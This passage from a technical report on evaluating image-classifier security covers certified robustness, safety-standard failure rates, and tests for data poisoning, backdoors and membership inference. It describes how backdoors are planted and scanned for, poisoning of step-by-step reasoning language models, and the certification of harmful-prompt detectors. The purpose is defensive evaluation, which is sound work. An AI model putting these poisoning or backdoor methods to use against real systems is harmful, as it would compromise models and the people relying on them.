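can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 97.7% becomes about 2.

The formula comes from working out how far a change of length d can lower the winning class's probability. The change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift separates the winning class from the rest, and that class's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which reaches 50% when d = R.

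Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the tester estimates it from the votes and uses the lower end of a confidence interval. More copies give a narrower interval and a larger R. The table shows R for σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies | R if 99% of copies agree | R if all copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The marketplace's bound of 8/255 per colour value allows a straight-line change of up to 1.74. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies changes of only about 4.4/255 per value. Certifying the full bound with this method would require noise with σ of at least 0.46, which would hide most of the detail in a small photograph. The team could still report certified accuracy at a smaller bound if it states that bound.

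The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the marketplace would have to run the vote on every upload to benefit from it. This multiplies the computation needed for each prediction by the number of copies. The smoothed classifier is also a different model, so the team would have to attack it separately before comparing the two bounds.

### What certificates cost

Testers commonly use about 100,000 copies per input. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), this took about 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. At that speed, certifying 1,000 marketplace images would take about four hours, and certifying all 10,000 would take nearly two days, so the job fits into the week.

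Often far fewer copies are enough. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that 10 to 100 times fewer copies typically shorten R by about 20% at the same confidence. They approximate the average result with n copies as

R(n) ≈ σ Φ⁻¹( p_A − z_α √( p_A(1 − p_A) / n ) )

where z_α depends on the confidence level. The penalty under the root shrinks quickly at first and then hardly at all, and the tester can use the formula to predict whether further copies are worth their cost. Images on which nearly all copies agree gain the most, as the last column of the table shows.

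A team that only needs to know whether each image meets a fixed bound can start with 1,000 copies per image, stop where R is already large enough, and test more copies of the images that fall just short. Because this repeats the test on some images, each test needs a stricter confidence level.

Using fewer noisy copies of each input also saves time on larger models. For models that take both images and text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reduced the time per input from 38 seconds to 2.8 by using 100 copies instead of 1,000, and obtained about 60% of the certified radius.

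The text-model certificates by Chen and colleagues were much more expensive. Chen and colleagues certified detectors of harmful prompts, using a million noisy copies of each of 50 prompts. The full set of experiments, covering several detectors and kinds of noise, took about two weeks on eight data-centre GPUs, or roughly 2,700 GPU-hours. This would cost about €8,000 at the €3 an hour assumed earlier. A detector based on GPT-4o was certified against about two changed tokens (words or pieces of words) on average.

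When the team recalculated its results with 100,000 copies instead of 1 million, the average certified radius for one kind of noise stayed at 1.64 tokens. With 10,000 copies, it fell to 1.39. The guarantee also depended on an extremely sensitive detector, which raised an alarm if its average score exceeded 0.0046%. With a threshold of 10%, the average certified radius was zero.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

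Cullen and colleagues argue that certification doesn't yet settle the question. A certificate guarantees that the model gives the same answer for all inputs close to the certified one, whether or not that answer is right. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class with a probability of 75% for every input, which makes it useless even though it is certified on every input. Adversarial examples can be certified too, so a certificate for a live input doesn't show that the input is free of tampering.

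They also point out that certificates for one kind of change give little assurance about others, such as rotating an image, and that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. They worry more that people will take the word "guarantee" at face value and neglect other protection.

Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is still better than none. They accept this, but think overconfidence could cancel the benefit. The second is that certificates are currently a tool for specialists, who can be expected to know the limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that managers and customers will hear about the guarantee without its conditions.

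The objection about wrong answers matters much less in a test before release, because the marketplace knows the true label of every test image and can count only those that the model both classifies correctly and certifies. For these images, the guarantee covers every attack within the certified bound, including attacks not yet invented, apart from a small statistical risk of error. The objection matters more after release, when sellers upload photographs without trustworthy labels.

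A more serious problem for the marketplace is that the guarantee covers only small changes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that certified bounds are typically still smaller than changes that people can't see. A certified accuracy of 30% at 2/255 would be solid evidence about very small changes, but it would not show whether the model meets its 50% requirement at 8/255.

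## Can a small test show that a model meets a safety-critical failure rate?

The marketplace can accept a classifier that gets half of all manipulated photographs wrong, but one that helps to brake a car may have to fail millions of times less often. Measuring such a low rate directly takes more test images than anyone can collect. In *Safety-critical computer vision*, Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023) propose a shortcut in which the tester attacks 100 images, measures how many wrong answers the attack causes per second, and compares the result with the limits in safety standards. This test can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe, and the result depends heavily on the speed of the computer.

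### The failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electrical and electronic systems, such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system, that protect people from hazards. It defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each ten times stricter than the one before. The standard has two scales for these levels, and which one applies depends on how often the system has to act.

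According to the instrument maker PR electronics, a system works in low-demand mode if it has to act less than once a year. For these systems, the standard limits the average probability of failure each time they have to act. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the bands for this probability. For systems that act more often or continuously, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

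| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Demands to test without a failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours to test without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (342 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,420 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,200 years) |

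The test lengths follow from the zero-failure formula, at 95% confidence and for the upper end of each band. For a failure rate of λ per hour and a test of T hours, the formula becomes

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05

so T is about 3/λ.

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on whether the failure rate is measured per demand or per hour. A test of 10,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a claim of SIL 3 per demand, but supporting SIL 3 per hour would take thousands of years of testing. A car's camera running at 30 images a second produces 108,000 images an hour. If every wrong answer were a dangerous failure, SIL 4 per hour would allow at most one error in about 11 trillion images.

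Most wrong answers are not dangerous failures, though. A single misread image between two correctly read ones may not affect the brakes. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that the hourly rate counts only hazardous failures that prevent the safety function from working. The limit applies to the entire safety-related system, which usually includes a sensor, a processor and an actuator, such as a valve.

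The numerical targets also mainly concern hardware, which fails at random as it wears out. Software instead fails whenever an input triggers a fault, so the standard prescribes methods for developing and checking software at each level rather than a number of test images.

### Why testing alone takes too long

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concludes that statistical testing cannot establish the failure rates that life-critical software needs. The last column of the table shows why, with the SIL 4 test taking 34,200 years. Running 1,000 copies of a system side by side would cut that to 34 years, but any change to the software in that time would mean starting again.

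Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models predict the future failure rate from the record of faults that developers have found and fixed, but they too need too much testing. In the other approach, separate teams write several versions of a program, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each of two versions fails once in 10,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, they will rarely fail together. But different programmers often find the same parts of a problem difficult, and confirming that their versions fail independently would take as much testing as confirming the original claim.

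A long period without failures also says less about the future than people may expect. Suppose a tester has no prior knowledge and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

∫ T e^(−λT) e^(−λs) dλ = T / (T + s)

with the integral running over all values of λ from zero upwards. A system that has run for one year without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another year, and about a 9% chance of lasting another ten. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly found that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is relatively modest. A tester can claim more only with other evidence, such as a mathematical proof about the program.

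Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic and argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case. Standards are unlikely to require this measurement because it won't be practical in every case. Ashmore worries that a developer who only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce the risk. This is compatible with the NASA result, because a measurement can be useful without showing a failure rate as low as one in 100 million hours.

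### Attacks as a shortcut

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth accept that ordinary testing takes too long. Their alternative rests on five steps.

1. Checking a safety-critical model with ordinary images would take between 10⁷ and 10¹² of them, and the team would have to repeat the test after every software change.
2. Dust, lens flare, poor light or a faulty sensor can accidentally alter an image in the same way as an attack. An attack therefore shows how the model behaves in the worst conditions.
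3. Attacks cause failures quickly, so a tester can measure failures per second with only a few images.
4. The failure rate under attack is an upper bound on the rate in real use, and the rate on unaltered images is a lower bound.
5. If the rate under attack is above the limit in the standard, the team should reject the model.

Engineers do something similar when they shake or heat a motor to make it wear out sooner. They know roughly how heat speeds up wear, so they can convert the result into years of normal use, but nobody has a formula for converting a model's failures under attack into failures caused by dust.

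Meyers and colleagues tested the method by attacking a small network for handwritten digits and a larger one for CIFAR-10, with hundreds of combinations of attacks and defences. Each attack ran for 10 iterations on 100 images, using a single V100, a data-centre GPU. No configuration came close to meeting the standard. The attacks caused roughly 0.1 failures per second on the digits and 100 per second on CIFAR-10. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer, succeeded on about 80% of images.

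The study puts the lower bound on the failure rate for unaltered images at roughly 10⁻⁴ failures per second, based on 99.96% accuracy on the digits, or four errors in 10,000 images. At that rate, four errors would take about 11 hours, or four seconds per image, which is implausibly slow for this GPU. The figure looks like the share of wrong answers (0.04%) with "per second" added by mistake.

### Per demand, per second or per year?

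The study's limits on acceptable failure rates also need correcting. Its table gives them in failures per second, with one column for systems that act continuously and one for those that act on demand.

The continuous column is roughly right. Dividing the SIL 4 band of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour by 3,600 gives 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ to 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per second, which the study rounds down to between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹².

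The on-demand column gives 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4, whereas the standard allows 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand. The study's limits are 10,000 times too strict at every level. A probability per demand has no unit of time, so converting it to a rate per second requires knowing how often demands occur. The column's figures match the standard's hourly bands, which suggests that someone copied them under the wrong heading.

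*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Meyers, 2025), gives the same numbers, but as failures per year. It also describes the first class as unacceptable and the fourth as acceptable. Those labels suit a ranking of risks but not safety integrity levels (SILs), because SIL 1 is a legitimate target for a system that needs to reduce a risk by a factor of only 10 to 100.

Correcting these mistakes wouldn't make the models in the 2023 study pass. A classifier that an attack fools on 80% of images exceeds all of these limits, if they apply to attacks at all. The mistakes would matter for a model that came close to passing, because a wrong unit can change whether it passes.

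### What 100 images can establish

If an attack fools a model on 80 of 100 random images, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 71% to 87%. A test of this size is therefore more than enough to reject the model if it must fail on fewer than 1% of such inputs.

If none of the 100 attacks succeeds, the tester can say only that the model's failure rate is below 3%, and only for that attack. Counting failures per second doesn't improve on this. At half a second per image, about the average in the 2023 study, the test lasts 50 seconds. If the model doesn't fail in that time, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.06 per second, or 216 per hour, which is more than 20 million times the SIL 1 limit. To show that the rate is below that limit, the attack would have to run without success for 34 years, as in the table.

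Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues argue in *Survival of the Cheapest* (2024, revised April 2026) that their precision depends on how accurately they measure time, not on the number of samples. Accurate timing does remove one source of error, but nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of images. For example, if 80 of 100 attacks succeed in 50 seconds, the rate is 1.6 per second, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 1.7 even if the clock is perfect.

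### Failures per second depend on the computer

The thesis defines the two failure rates as

benign failure rate = wrong answers on unaltered inputs / prediction time

adversarial failure rate = wrong answers on attacked inputs / attack time

The marketplace's first test shows what happens when the two rates have different denominators. The table assumes 530 gradient steps a second, as before, and a forward pass that takes a third as long as a gradient step.

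| Test on 1,000 images | Wrong answers | Time | Wrong answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 60 | 0.6 seconds | 95 |
| One-step attack | 390 | 1.9 seconds | 207 |
| PGD, 100 gradient steps per image | 477 | 189 seconds | 2.5 |

PGD causes eight times as many wrong answers as no attack, but its rate of wrong answers per second is almost 40 times lower. The supposed lower bound, no attack, is therefore far above the supposed upper bound, PGD. The one-step attack has the highest rate only because it finishes so quickly. A tester who looked for the most failures per second would choose it over PGD, even though it misses 91 adversarial examples that PGD finds.

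A faster GPU would raise all three failure rates without changing any answers, because the model would get more images wrong in the same time. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2023 study and take it as a sign that the weakness lies in the model and that more computing power won't fix it. They are right, but this is also a reason to report the share of images on which the attack succeeds, which is the same on any computer.

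Time matters to an attacker. Cryptographers call a code broken if someone can crack it in a feasible amount of time, and Meyers and colleagues want to judge models the same way. Counting the gradient steps or queries an attack needs would measure this effort without depending on the speed of the tester's computer.

The attack is also not a worst case. According to the 2023 study, none of its attacks is provably the fastest, so they can only underestimate the true failure rate under attack. The study argues that this strengthens its conclusion, since a better attack would make the models look even worse. That argument supports rejecting a model. But a team that wants to accept a model needs the upper bound in the fourth step, and an underestimate can't provide it.

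There is a second gap between attacks and real use. Within the perturbation bound, a deliberate search should do more damage than dust that changes the input by the same amount. The test doesn't measure how the model handles inputs outside the bound, such as a snow-covered road sign or a vehicle unlike any in its training data. Meyers and colleagues agree that the gap between their two estimates needs more research, but consider it unimportant for current models because both estimates are so far above the limits.

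### How the survival model works

Later papers by the group add survival analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how long patients live or machines last. Here it estimates how long a model withstands an attack. Let h(t) be the rate of failure at time t among the cases that have not failed yet. The probability of surviving beyond time t is then

S(t) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ h(u) du )

The group uses accelerated failure time models, which assume that each condition stretches or shrinks a standard survival curve S₀:

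S(t) = S₀(t/φ), with φ = exp(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

The x values describe the conditions, such as the size of the change to the image, the type of GPU or the model's prediction time. The statistician estimates their effects, the θ values, from the data. If half the images fail within 10 milliseconds under standard conditions, half will fail within 12 milliseconds under a condition with a φ of 1.2.

The expected survival time is the area under the curve,

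E[T] = ∫₀^(t*) S(u) du

where t* is the longest time in the data. This formula puts a ceiling on the result. If no attack ever succeeds, S(u) stays at 1 and E[T] equals t*, so a perfect model's score depends only on how long the tester kept attacking.

The GPU study also has no failure times for individual images, because the researchers timed each batch and divided by the number of images in it. Their attack was ART's one-step fast gradient method, so waiting longer would not have made a surviving image fail. The "survival time" therefore mostly reflects how long the calculation takes. An effort curve for an iterative attack like PGD would be a more natural measure of survival.

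### Is a model broken if attacking it costs less than training it?

Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, turn the survival time into a measure of cost:

ratio = training time per image / expected survival time per image

A ratio above 1 means that breaking the model takes less time than training it, and the researchers advise discarding any such model. For example, if training takes 6 milliseconds per image and the expected survival time is 2 milliseconds, the ratio is 3. They consider even this standard generous to the developer, because training needs many thousands of images while an attacker may need only a few.

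The ratio can get worse when a developer does extra work that has no effect on security. If the developer trains the same model for twice as long and its survival time stays at 2 milliseconds, the ratio rises to 6, although the model is no easier to attack. Adversarial training, the defence that has lasted best, scores badly because it also lengthens training. The study excluded it because of the running time and concentrated on defences that alter the model's inputs or outputs.

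A low ratio doesn't make a model safe either, because a slow attack may still be worth the attacker's time. However fast the attack is, security depends on whether it costs the attacker more than it gains them. For the marketplace, the team should compare the cost of altering a photograph with the fee that a seller saves.

The same study compared ResNet networks of different depths and found that deeper ones survived slightly longer. Meyers and colleagues attribute this more to slower predictions than to real robustness. A developer could therefore lengthen a model's survival time by adding a delay, without making the model more robust.

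### Does a lower-cost GPU make a model more robust?

*Survival of the Cheapest* compared three GPUs using a $1,000 research grant. The study ran 1,000 trials for each GPU on each of three sets of small images, or 9,000 in all. Each trial trained a model with different settings and attacked 100 images. About 88% of the grant went on GPUs, or less than ten cents per trial.

| GPU | Price per hour | Maximum power | Memory bandwidth |
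|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $2.55 | 250 watts | 900 GB/s |
| P100 | $1.60 | 250 watts | 732 GB/s |
| L4 | $0.81 | 72 watts | 300 GB/s |

The prices are Google's from December 2023. Memory bandwidth is how fast a GPU can move data in and out of its memory.

The survival model fitted the data well. Its concordance, the share of pairs of results it orders correctly, was about 0.83 on held-out data, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its predicted failure probabilities were off by at most one percentage point on average. This makes it useful for comparing settings similar to those in the trials, but it doesn't help confirm a failure rate of one in a million, because an average error of one percentage point is 10,000 times that rate.

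Meyers and colleagues report that survival was about 20% longer on the L4 than on the V100, at 75% lower cost. But accuracy under attack was almost the same on all three GPUs. If the attacks fool about as many images on each GPU, longer survival mainly means that the attack takes longer, which is expected because the L4 has a third of the V100's memory bandwidth. The survival model adjusts for prediction time, which should remove part of this effect, but an attack also has to calculate gradients, and the L4 may be slower at that too.

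The GPUs also differed in precision, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers tested different levels of precision on the L4 using feature squeezing, a defence that stores each colour value with fewer bits. They suggest that the extra precision of the other two GPUs only adds noise to 8-bit images. Testing this explanation would require the same precision settings on all three GPUs.

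Even a real 20% gain would offer little protection. A white-box attacker has a copy of the model and can run it on any GPU, so moving the marketplace's own copy to an L4 wouldn't slow that attacker. A black-box attacker has to wait for the marketplace's server, but a limit on uploads slows the attacker far more.

The claimed saving of 75% is also too high. At the listed prices, an hour on the L4 costs 68% less than an hour on the V100. The saving on a whole job is smaller if the L4 takes longer, and disappears if it takes 3.15 times as long. A job whose speed depended entirely on memory bandwidth would take three times as long on the L4 and cost only 5% less. The researchers found no significant difference between the GPUs in the power used for training and attacks, and they report that cost followed power closely. For a team that wants to save money, the cost of a whole job is therefore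 a better basis for comparison than the hourly price.

The study has other limits, most of which Meyers and colleagues state. They tested one network and one attack, on images small enough to fit in the GPU's memory. They expect larger models to do better on GPUs with more bandwidth. The attacks could change each value by up to one standard deviation. If one standard deviation is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest changes were eight times the marketplace's bound. The researchers say the method would extend to other attacks, but leave black-box, poisoning and membership inference attacks to later work.

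Such a survival model is still useful because each trial takes little compute. A team with hundreds of possible settings could use it to discard the least promising ones, then test the rest with stronger attacks. The team should compare settings by the share of images that survive, so that a slow model doesn't rank higher just because it is slow.

### From wrong answers to dangerous failures

The 2023 study argues that every component must meet the safety limit by itself, and so gives no credit to a separate detector or backup. Schneider Electric's account of the standard, in which the hourly limit covers the entire safety-related system, points to a different calculation:

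dangerous failures per hour = attacks per hour × share that succeed × share of wrong answers that cause harm

Take a warehouse robot that uses a classifier to recognise people and has a separate laser scanner to stop it before a collision. Suppose someone wears a pattern that could fool the classifier once every 1,000 hours, the attack succeeds 48% of the time, and the scanner misses 1% of people. The result is

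0.001 × 0.48 × 0.01 = 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

which is within the SIL 1 band, although the classifier fails about half the time under attack. The team can measure the success rate with an ordinary attack test. It can also show that the scanner misses fewer than 1% of people if 299 trials pass without a failure.

The frequency of attacks is much harder to establish, because people will attack more often once they learn that the attacks work. The multiplication is also valid only if the scanner and the classifier fail independently, an assumption that Butler and Finelli questioned for separate versions of a program. If the clothing that fools the classifier also absorbs the scanner's laser, the scanner may fail whenever the classifier does. The rate would then be 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, a hundred times higher and far outside the SIL 1 band. The team therefore has to test the scanner on the same people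 and clothing that fooled the classifier.

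## What do tests for poisoning, data leakage and model theft require?

The marketplace's plan left out poisoning, extraction and membership inference because each was either impractical or pointless for an attacker. All three would belong in the plan if the company started retraining the classifier every month on sellers' photographs, some of which show the inside of their homes, and selling the classifier's predictions to other shops.

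In an evasion test, the team can attack thousands of images on one finished model. Poisoning happens during training, so each observation in a poisoning test requires training a new model. The strongest membership inference tests compare the target with dozens of other models, and an extraction test involves building a stolen copy of the target. The time needed for these last three tests therefore depends mostly on how long a model takes to train. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained a small image classifier in about seven minutes. The table compares that classifier with a model that takes ten hours to train.

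| Test | Models to train | At 7 minutes each | At 10 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, to rule out a success rate above 14% | 20 | 2.3 hours | 8 days |
| Poisoning, to rule out a success rate above 1% | 299 | 35 hours | 125 days |
| Membership inference, 64 shadow models | 64 | 7.5 hours | 27 days |
| Membership inference, 256 shadow models | 256 | 30 hours | 107 days |
| Privacy audit in one training run | 1 | 7 minutes | 10 hours |
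| Extraction, five stolen copies | 5 | 35 minutes | 2 days |

For the small classifier, all six tests together fit into a week on one GPU. For the ten-hour model, only the last two do.

### Poisoning

A poisoner may want the model to misclassify one particular photograph, or may plant a backdoor that makes the model put any photograph with a certain pattern into a chosen category. To test the first kind of attack, the team picks a target photograph and a wrong category, alters some of the training images, trains a model from a new random start and checks whether it puts the target in that category. Each trained model gives only one yes-or-no result.

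*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) based every experiment on the same 20 trials, each with its own target, wrong class, set of poisoned images and starting weights. If an attack fails in all 20 trials, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

on its success rate. An attack that works one time in ten would still have a 12% chance of failing in all 20. Success rates in the middle of the range are even less certain. If 8 of 20 attacks succeed, the Wilson interval runs from 22% to 61%.

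A team can test for a backdoor by pasting the trigger on 1,000 test images and counting how many the model puts in the wrong category. This measures that model's backdoor precisely, but all 1,000 results depend on one training run, so they give little evidence about whether the same poison would work on next month's model.

A model's accuracy on clean inputs gives almost no warning of a backdoor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in small image classifiers worked on 97% to 100% of triggered images. The largest drop in accuracy on clean images was 3.3 percentage points, when 20% of the training data was poisoned. Few attackers could alter that much data, so a test should poison only as much as a realistic attacker could. For example, if the photographs come from a marketplace whose largest seller supplies 200 of the 50,000 used for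 training, the test should poison no more than 0.4% of them.

The team also can't rely on a success rate from a published study. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that results were highly sensitive to the test set-up and might not apply in realistic conditions.

A team that can't retrain its model many times can instead fine-tune the finished model, meaning train it a little further, on data that includes the poison. This is much faster than full training, but it doesn't show what happens when the poison is present from the start. That limitation doesn't matter if the marketplace's monthly update is itself a fine-tuning run, because the test then follows the real procedure.

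Another option is to poison a smaller model. A successful attack on it is a useful warning, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the full model is safe. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), poisoning attacks on language models that reason step by step were more successful with larger models and more passes through the training data. Short runs on small models could therefore miss an attack that works on the full model. Image classifiers may behave differently, so the team should train at least one or two full-size models as a check.

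The team can also scan for backdoors without training anything. One kind of scan looks for the smallest patch that makes the model put almost any photograph in a given category, and repeats the search for every category. If one category needs a much smaller patch than the others, it may have a backdoor. Another kind groups the training images by the model's internal response to them and flags any category whose images form two distinct groups. A scan can miss triggers of a kind it wasn't designed to find. It also examines only the current model and data, so it doesn't show how easily someone could poison the next version. To check the scanner, the team can plant a backdoor in one model and see whether the scan finds it.

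ART includes both kinds of scan. To use its poisoning attacks, the team has to write the loop that retrains the model and counts the successes.

### Why average accuracy misleads

A simple version of membership inference needs no extra models. A model usually makes smaller errors on its training data, so the attacker guesses that a record was in the training set if the model's error on it is small.

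In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested an attack that treats small errors as a sign that an image was in the training set. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% benign accuracy. On equal numbers of members (images from the training set) and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time, which suggests a leak, but it was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where it was most confident of membership. It did better than guessing overall because it was good at recognising non-members.

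The researchers also compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. On this measure, the simple attack found 0% of members.

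Measuring a low false-positive rate requires many non-members. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 non-members produce ten false positives on average. If the team sees exactly ten, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 1,000 non-members, the team would expect only one false positive, which is too few to set a threshold. Some studies report results at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, where the team would need a million non-members to expect ten false positives.

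The marketplace's 10,000 test images are just enough for 0.1%, if they resemble the training photographs. If sellers took the training photographs in summer and the test photographs in winter, an attack could tell the two sets apart by the lighting and appear to find a leak.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Some photographs are easy for any model, so a small error on one is weak evidence that it was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) accounts for this by estimating the expected error for each record separately.

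1. Train a number of shadow models, each on a random half of the available records, so that every record is in the training data of half the models.
2. For each record, get the probability p that each shadow model gives to the right class, and convert it to a score, φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit two bell curves for each record, one to the scores from models trained on it ("in") and one to the scores from the other models ("out").
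4. Get the target model's score s for the record and calculate Λ = (height of the "in" curve at s) / (height of the "out" curve at s).
5. Flag the record as a member if Λ is above a threshold that gives the chosen false-positive rate.

Suppose the target model gives the right class a probability of 98.9% for two photographs, which is a score of 4.5. The first shows an unusual lamp. Its scores average 5 in models trained on it and 2 in the others, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Then

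Λ = exp( −(4.5 − 5)²/2 + (4.5 − 2)²/2 ) = e³ ≈ 20

so the score is 20 times as likely if the lamp was in the training set. The second photograph shows an ordinary white mug, with averages of 5.2 and 5.0. Here Λ is 0.89, which is slight evidence against membership. The simple attack would have treated the two photographs alike.

With 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 8.4% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10. Its average accuracy was 63.8%, only a few points above the simple attack's. Each model took about six minutes to train, so training all 256 took about 26 hours.

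A tester can reduce this computation by training no more than 64 shadow models, because Carlini and colleagues found little benefit beyond that number. With fewer than 64, the attack worked better when all records shared one estimate of the curves' width. An offline version uses only shadow models that were not trained on the record, so a tester can train them once and reuse them for new records. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, its true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than the original attack's. Querying the target with both the original and a mirrored copy of each image raised the true-positive rate from 5.6% to 7.5% with almost no extra computation.

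*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) calls LiRA too computationally demanding for most realistic scenarios. That is fair for a large model, but the marketplace could run LiRA in a day or so. RMIA, the attack introduced in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, is worth considering for a team that can train only one comparison model. With one such model on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RMIA ranked a random member above a random non-member 87% of the time, compared with 69% for LiRA. According to Jebreel and colleagues, LiRA outperforms RMIA when the attacker has more than 128 comparison models.

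ART has no ready-made version of LiRA, so a specialised tool is better for running it. Carlini and colleagues published their code in the TensorFlow Privacy repository, and the ML Privacy Meter library also has a version.

### How reliable are the results?

LiRA is still the main benchmark for membership inference, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), but recent work has found several problems with how testers use it.

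Jebreel and colleagues argue that earlier tests used models that were unusually easy to attack. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in three ways and attacked each with 256 shadow models.

| Training | Benign accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA study | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.5% |

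Better training both reduced the leakage and improved accuracy. A team should therefore train its shadow models with the same procedure as the real model, because leakage measured on a carelessly trained shadow model could be many times too high.

An attacker can also trust a flag less when members make up a smaller share of the candidates. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 photographs, of which 100 were in the training set. At a true-positive rate of 2.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack flags about 3 members and 10 non-members, so about one flag in five is correct. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the same rates would make 96% of flags correct.

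The list of flagged records also changes from run to run. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the whole attack 12 times with different random seeds and a target false-positive rate of 0.001%. Together, the runs flagged 4,833 different records, but only 367 appeared in all 12. The ranking of records by risk was much more stable, so a team that wants to remove risky photographs should take a generous share from the top of the ranking. The instability doesn't make a released model safe, because an attacker has only that one model to attack.

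Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, found two errors that make leaks look larger than they are. One comes from training every shadow model on part of the same pool of records. The models overlap, so their scores vary less than they would with fresh data, and the "in" and "out" curves look too narrow. If each model uses N of the N₊ records in the pool, the simplest correction divides the measured variance by

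f = 1 − N/N₊

At the usual f of 0.5, the curves become 1.41 times as wide. For the lamp, this would cut the chance of detecting membership at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 46% to 17%. The simple correction can overcorrect, because some of the variation comes from randomness in training and doesn't depend on the pool.

The other error comes from applying one threshold to all records, which gives some a much higher false-positive rate than others. Jälkö and colleagues rescale each record's scores by the mean and width of its "out" curve before combining them. With this change, a test with 64 shadow models gave an average close to that of a reference test with 4,096. Both corrections are calculations on existing scores, so there is little reason to leave them out.

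Even a correct average can hide people at high risk. Jälkö and colleagues cite a result from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), in which the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for an individual record. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in medical AI. The number of high-risk patients grew with model size, and under-represented groups faced disproportionately high risk. The researchers recommend assessing each patient's risk before release, according to TUM (2026), the university where some of them work. For the marketplace, this means looking closely at unusual photographs as well as reporting the average.

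### Privacy audits in one training run

Some developers train with differential privacy, a method that adds noise so that no single record can affect the model much. The guarantee says that for any set of outcomes,

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε. A privacy audit attacks the model to find a lower limit, and if the two contradict each other, the proof or the code probably contains a mistake.

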